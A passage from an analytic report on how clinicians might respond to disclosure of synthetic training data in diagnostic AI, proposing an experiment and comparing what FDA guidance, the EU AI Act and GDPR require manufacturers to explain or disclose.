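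Such an experiment could use the classifier from the earlier example, which learned from 80 real ill patients, 7,840 generated ones and 7,920 healthy ones. All the clinicians would judge the same real patients, with the same advice from the classifier and the same results from its tests on real patients. Researchers would show each clinician one of four statements about the training data, chosen at random.

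| Group | Statement about the training data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Total only | 7,920 ill cases and 7,920 healthy ones |
| Label | The same totals, and a note that some ill cases are synthetic |
| Full record | 80 real and 7,840 generated ill cases, the generator used, and the forms of the disease missing from the data |

The "total only" statement is true but misleading, so the researchers would have to correct it afterwards. Half of each group, again chosen at random, would also receive explanations, to test whether the explanations make clinicians more or less attentive to the record.

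Each clinician might judge 24 patients and receive wrong advice on six of them, chosen at random. Three of the six errors should come from a real flaw in the generated cases, such as a form of the disease that the generator never produced, and the other three should be ordinary mistakes. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before and after seeing the advice and rate their trust in it. The researchers could then count separately how often each group adopted correct advice and resisted wrong advice, as Chanda and colleagues did with citations.

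Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often clinicians follow wrong advice would take about 385 decisions on wrong advice per group, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. If each clinician made six such decisions, each group would need 64 clinicians. Decisions by the same clinician resemble one another, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise that number to about 96. Four groups would then need nearly 400 clinicians, fewer than Jabbour and colleagues recruited. Testing whether explanations alter the effect of disclosure would take many more.

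The design would test two predictions. If Khan and colleagues are right that clinicians object to synthetic data, the "label" group should follow the model less often than the group that read nothing. Patients would be worse off if those clinicians rejected right and wrong advice equally. If Koul and colleagues are right about "synthetic trust", the "total only" group should follow the model too often, including when it is wrong. The best result for disclosure would be that the "full record" group overrides the model more often for patients with the missing form of the disease and follows it as before for everyone else.

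Trust ratings alone would not distinguish these outcomes. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiology experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation changed how readily doctors accepted advice, mostly without their awareness. A statement about training data could have a similar effect. That effect might fade after weeks of use, so researchers should test the same clinicians again later. Only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review followed AI-assisted decisions over time.

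## Regulations and device records: what must be disclosed and explained

Clinicians can respond to the use of synthetic training cases only if someone tells them about it. Researchers would do so in an experiment, but in ordinary practice the decision falls to the manufacturer, which has little reason to disclose more than regulators require. Rules can require explanations of predictions, a record of where the data came from, both or neither, and the information may go to a regulator, a hospital or a patient. A manufacturer could therefore give a regulator the whole history of its training data and tell the radiologist who uses the device none of it.

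### What the FDA wants manufacturers to document

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease from scans counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the most specific American text on synthetic data. It lists what manufacturers should put in an application, including, if they used synthetic data, an explanation of "how the data were generated and why they are fit-for-purpose".

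A thorough account of how the data were generated, or their provenance, would cover the generator, the real patients it learned from and the number of cases it produced. Fitness for purpose is vaguer. For records from routine care, the FDA explains it as relevance and reliability, but the agency does not define it for synthetic data. A developer could cite a matched comparison on real patients, an audit for missing forms of the disease, or just a low FID, and the draft gives reviewers no standard for choosing among them.

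The FDA defines synthetic data as artificial data that generally reproduce the patterns of patient data but contain no real information about individuals. Audits have found that synthetic data can contain such information. Many of the scans that Dar and colleagues generated were near-copies of real patients' scans, so a manufacturer would have to search for copies before claiming that its data fit the definition.

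Other entries in the draft cover parts of the same history. Manufacturers should describe any data augmentation or synthesis and name the dataset behind any pre-trained model. But these entries concern the models inside the device, and a generator normally stays with the developer. A manufacturer who read the list literally might therefore leave out the images used to pretrain the generator, before it was trained on the company's own patient data. That would be a serious omission, since pretraining can account for much of a generator's benefit.

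The draft is stricter about test patients. They should generally come from different hospitals than the training patients, and the FDA suggests that three or more sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. Manufacturers should also keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. The FDA warns that a classifier can learn to recognise a ruler in photographs of melanomas rather than the melanoma itself, and that this fault is hard to find if the test photographs have rulers too. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found the same problem with black frames. Their generators exaggerated the frames, and their ordinary test barely revealed the problem.

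Clinicians would learn much less than the FDA. The draft recommends that the labelling, which includes the user manual, describe the source, study sites, sample size and demographics of the development data. This list does not mention synthetic data. A company that trained its classifier on 80 real ill patients and 7,840 generated ones could report a sample size of 7,920 ill cases and appear to follow the recommendation. "Source" arguably covers the generator, but a company could take it to mean only the hospitals.

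One example in the FDA's draft comes closer to what clinicians need. If the training data include only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the FDA thinks users may benefit from knowing this when the device suggests that form as a diagnosis. The FDA adds that disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it. A manufacturer whose generator missed a form of the disease might therefore have to do more than add a warning, such as fix the classifier or narrow its approved use.

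The FDA posts public summaries of most authorised devices online. Under the draft, the summaries should also include the size and source of the training data, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, and a company could argue that its generator's design is a trade secret.

The draft recommends that manufacturers tell users what an output means and how to use it, and that they describe any heatmap or similar display they include. It does not call for explanations of individual predictions. The FDA warns that such displays can significantly mislead users and recommends validating them with the intended users. The decision experiments support this caution, but they give less support to the FDA's case for model cards, which are short standard summaries of a device. The agency recommends model cards partly because research shows that they can increase users' trust, but more trust helps patients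 only when the device is reliable enough to justify it.

The draft guidance does not bind manufacturers, and the final version won't strictly bind them either, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations. They still have a strong reason to follow it, because the FDA decides on their applications. In October 2026 the agency listed the draft among the documents it most wants to complete within twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans a draft on generative AI. The wait is not unusual, since guidance typically takes three to six years to develop, according to a talk by FDA scientist Elena Sizikova that the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *FDA Grand Rounds on Synthetic Data* (2024).

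### Decision support that is not a device

Another American rule does make clinicians' understanding a condition, but for a different kind of product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance, explains how the agency interprets the Act's four conditions:

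1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

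Software must meet all four conditions to avoid being regulated as a device. An image classifier fails the condition on images, however good its explanations are, so it remains a device. The FDA slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) give the example of software that drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's own findings. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against that software, but it will if the software also analyses the image.

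The condition on reviewing the basis therefore applies only to software seeking the exemption. A company whose software fails the condition can still sell it, but only by going through device regulation, where the FDA does not require software to explain its predictions.

Models that work on tables of measurements can qualify. One of the FDA's examples predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a single blood test. The software fails the condition on recommendations because it gives one specific output, but the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules when only one output is clinically appropriate. This exception doesn't cover software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a clinician under time pressure can't properly review the basis for the prediction, or software that uses genetic variants with no established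 relevance to the recommendation.

For exempt software, the full text that the FDA (2026) reissued on 29 January recommends a plain-language account of the method, the results of validation studies, and a description of the data that lets clinicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The software should also point out each patient's missing or unexpected values, and the FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the case.

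The guidance does not mention synthetic data, but its purpose arguably requires companies to disclose it. A clinician who knows only the total number of ill people in the training data, real and synthetic combined, can't judge whether those people resemble the clinic's patients.

Oddly, a simple risk calculator has to show clinicians its basis to stay outside regulation, while an image classifier, which is much harder to understand, does not. One defence is that the FDA examines the classifier before it is used, so doctors don't have to check it alone. The strength of that defence depends on how much manufacturers tell the FDA about their training data, and outsiders can see only what is made public.

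### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI diagnostic devices under both its medical device law and the AI Act of 2024. The AI Act's data rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that is itself a medical device if an outside body must assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need this assessment. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Hospitals that use the system are deployers and have lighter duties.

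The AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Most classifiers in the published training experiments are therefore exempt until someone turns them into products.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom hospitals will use the system. Providers must examine the data for biases, identify gaps and work out how to address them. They must also have suitable practices for collecting data and tracking where it came from.

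The article neither forbids generated cases nor exempts them from these standards. A provider with data on only 80 ill patients could present generated cases as its way of addressing a gap. It would then have to defend the enlarged dataset as representative, which is hard if the generator mostly repeats the common form of the disease. A dataset in which half the patients are ill doesn't match any clinic, but the Act requires "appropriate" properties, not natural proportions. A provider that corrected the risk scores afterwards could reasonably argue that the balance was appropriate.

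Article 10 governs how providers handle data, and a separate part of the Act requires them to document it. Their technical documentation must state where the training data came from and how they obtained, selected and labelled it. For synthetic cases, a sensible reading would include the generator and the patients whose data trained it. The documentation goes to the assessing body and the authorities, not to clinicians.

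The Act's explicit mention of synthetic data in this context concerns privacy rather than quality. As first adopted, Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, the rule is now in a new Article 4a and extends beyond high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists considering synthetic data first as one of the mandatory safeguards.

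In medicine, that preference could backfire. If a generator was trained on few patients from one ethnic group, its artificial patients can't reveal how a classifier treats the kinds of patient the generator missed. A developer who tested for bias only on artificial patients could conclude that the classifier was fair when it wasn't. The original wording allowed an exception if a provider could show that synthetic data would not work.

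Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate images to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, which could help people trace the images. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Orrick. It is less clear whether the duty covers a generator that a device company builds only to train its own classifier. If it does, the marks would resemble the permanent labels that He and colleagues want for synthetic medical records.

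The way generated images are marked affects training. A watermark hidden in the pixels of generated images of ill patients could give a classifier a shortcut, just as the grain left by a generator could. A label stored separately from the pixels avoids this problem, as long as nobody removes it when copying the file.

### When the European duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 10 and 13. Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies.

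Orrick reports that stand-alone high-risk systems on the market before their own deadline have to comply with the Act only if they are substantially modified later. If the same principle holds for devices, a classifier first sold in July 2028 could stay in hospitals for years without its training data meeting Article 10. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified, which may affect publicly run hospitals.

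The AI Act's duties for medical devices could be reduced before they take effect. Manufacturers' associations wanted devices to follow only the device rules, and the European Parliament proposed something similar, but the final compromise kept devices under both the device rules and the AI Act. The European Commission can still limit some AI Act requirements where device law already contains equivalent ones. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. It was still pending when Taylor Wessing described it in 2026.

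The reform's effect on generated training data would depend largely on whether lawmakers carried Article 10 over into the device rules. Those rules, which date from 2017, require manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, but they have no chapter on training data comparable to Article 10. If the reform dropped the article without replacing it, what manufacturers had to disclose about the data's provenance would again depend on what each assessing body chose to request.

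### What hospitals would learn

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The providers' instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of patients.

The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capability to provide information that helps explain its output. A classifier that produces only a score has no such capability to describe, so Article 13 doesn't clearly oblige a provider to add explanations. On this reading, a provider can comply with good instructions about what a risk of 20% means and how often the device is wrong. But a court could read the article more strictly and decide that hospitals can't interpret a bare score at all.

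The article also makes disclosure of training data conditional. The instructions must include relevant information about the datasets when appropriate, given the system's purpose. The article does not make cases relevant simply because they are generated. The argument for disclosing them is strongest when they change what a doctor should expect, for example when the training data contain no real patients with an unpigmented melanoma. A provider that considered its generated images harmless could leave them out of the instructions and defend the decision.

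Article 14 adds that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning in the manual may not be enough, since many clinicians in the decision experiments followed wrong advice even with explanations on the screen. A provider that took Article 14 seriously would test whether its users catch errors.

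### Patients' right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system. They can demand clear and meaningful information about the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

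The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act generally does not cover diagnostic devices. It applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public services. Diagnostic devices normally become high-risk through Annex I, which lists regulated products. A patient who believes a classifier missed a cancer therefore can't use Article 86 to find out why.

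Emergency care is an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging patients who need urgent treatment. Software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency probably falls under the right to an explanation. It is less clear whether the right covers software that moves a suspected stroke to the top of a radiologist's reading list, since that software sorts scans rather than arriving patients. Even where the right applies, the hospital only has to explain the decision about one patient, and Article 86 does not mention training data.

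The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a separate right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data.

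The court also ruled that a company can't satisfy the right to an explanation by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step. It may be enough to tell people how far changes in their personal data would have altered the result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

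This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A radiologist who reads a scan and also consults a classifier normally makes the decision, so the patient would have no claim. But in an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court treated the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue the same about a doctor who nearly always adopts a classifier's diagnosis. Both rulings concern credit, so it is unclear whether a court would accept this argument in medicine.

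If a court did accept it, the patient would receive a prediction explanation, which describes how their own scan or blood values led to the result. This explanation would not reveal that 99% of the ill patients in the training data came from a generator, because the right concerns the patient's personal data and how the system used them.

### What public device records reveal

The FDA's public records show that little of a device's history reaches doctors. By 5 December 2025 the agency had authorised 1,357 AI-based devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Only 0.3% of the radiology tools had registered trials. Philosophers such as London accept opaque devices if they have been carefully tested, but that argument is harder to use when so few trials exist.

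Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, searched the FDA's public summaries, product web pages and the papers listed there for details of how developers built 98 radiology devices that detect, diagnose or triage disease. They found no instructions given to the experts who labelled the training images, and the training data were accessible for only one device. For 56 devices, they found no account of how the developer decided which patients were really ill. For another 27, the sources mentioned expert judgement but not the experts' qualifications.

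These omissions concern real images, but labels on generated images need even more explanation because another classifier may have assigned them, as happened with Segal's X-rays. A doctor who can't find out who labelled the real images is unlikely to learn how the generated ones were labelled.

The authorisation route partly explains the gaps. Most of these devices go through the 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Youssef and colleagues traced 25 diagnostic devices back to two ancestors, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. The manufacturer of one device for detecting breast cancer on mammograms had claimed equivalence to the fracture detector. The public record therefore shows which earlier product a device was judged equivalent to, but seldom which patients' data it was trained on.

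Journal articles sometimes include more information about a device than its FDA summary does. HMP Global Learning Network reports that, among authorised AI devices for dementia, two had validation data in their FDA summaries and ten had them in peer-reviewed articles. Eight of the ten articles gave the patients' ages, but neither FDA summary did.

Some FDA product categories allow artificial training data. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines category QIH, for software that automatically processes radiological images, as including algorithms "trained with clinical and/or artificial data". The definition also states that the training data typically affect how well the device performs. The definition of category QVD uses the same phrase for software that measures structures in images and follows an agreed plan for later changes.

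The phrase shows that the FDA expects some manufacturers to train on artificial data and does not rule it out. It does not define artificial data or require companies to disclose it. Both categories consist mainly of tools that process or measure images and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, so they are weak evidence about diagnostic classifiers.

A device's place in the QIH category does not show what data it was trained on. The FDA cleared Subtle Medical's SubtleSYNTH under QIH in July 2024. RegDataLab's *510(k) K241329*, a copy of the clearance record, includes the category's definition but does not state whether the company trained the product on clinical data, synthetic data or both.

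Searching the records for "synthetic" is also misleading, because the word often describes a device's input or output rather than its training data. Saige-Dx, a breast cancer detector, accepts "synthetic images", according to a device record from Innolitics. These are flat views that software computes from the patient's own three-dimensional mammogram, and they raise the same question as the neurosurgeons' synthetic CT scans.

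No known record of an authorised diagnostic device discloses that the developer trained it on synthetic patient data. Manufacturers may avoid such data, or they may describe it only in confidential files. The public records can't show which explanation is right, given how much information about real training images Youssef and colleagues found missing.

### The FDA's own simulated patients

The FDA researches synthetic data as well as regulating devices. According to the FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, its scientists study whether artificial data can supplement patient datasets, because real images are costly to collect, raise privacy concerns and are scarce for rare diseases. Much of this work uses physical simulation rather than a generator trained on patients' images.

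To make a synthetic mammogram, software starts with a digital model of a breast, compresses it as a mammography machine would, inserts a mass and simulates X-rays passing through the breast. Researchers can change the breast's density, the size of the mass and the radiation dose one at a time. Sizikova described a set of 45,000 such mammograms, which other researchers can use to find the conditions in which an AI system performs worse than its average.

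Simulation avoids several weaknesses of generators. The researchers place the mass themselves, so its label does not depend on a radiologist or another classifier. The images also reflect the researchers' knowledge of physics and anatomy, which comes from outside any hospital's archive. In the theory's terms, the procedure is open, so it can add information that 80 patients did not supply.

Sizikova explained why learning from images alone is risky. An X-ray flattens a three-dimensional body, so the image loses information. A generator trained only on images can therefore create impossible anatomy, and it can pass on biases in its training patient sample.

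Simulated images can take much longer to develop and produce, and they may look less realistic. Their usefulness also depends on the simulator's assumptions. If it models the wrong kind of tumour, the results will be precise but won't apply to real patients.

The FDA's scientists use synthetic images mainly to test AI. For example, they check how software reads simulated head scans of children, whom researchers can't expose to radiation just to collect data. Some of their work also concerns training. In one project, simulated skin photographs with common artefacts improved software that outlines lesions. In another, a diffusion model learned from tissue images and outlines of the cells. A pathologist confirmed that its output looked very realistic, but that alone doesn't show that the images improve a classifier.

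Sizikova's group has also designed a scorecard for reporting how researchers evaluated a synthetic dataset. A manufacturer could use something like it to answer the question about fitness for purpose in the draft guidance. The FDA presents such tools as aids that do not replace its review, so neither a good scorecard nor the agency's own use of simulated images counts as approval of a company's generated training cases.

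### Explanation, provenance or neither

None of the rules in the table specifically requires a manufacturer to tell clinicians how many of its training cases were synthetic.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Prediction explanation | Data provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices (2025) | Nobody; it guides device manufacturers | No, but manufacturers should validate any they offer | Yes, to the FDA; less detail for users |
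| FDA guidance on decision support (2026) | Nobody; it guides developers who want to stay outside device regulation | Yes, a basis that clinicians can review | A description of the data, for clinicians |
| AI Act, Article 10 and technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems; for devices, from August 2028 | No | Yes, for assessors and authorities |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The same providers, from the same date | Only a description of any capability the system has | When appropriate, to hospitals |
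| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of Annex III systems, so not most diagnostic devices | Yes, to the affected person | No |
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | Organisations that make solely automated decisions | Yes, to the affected person | No |
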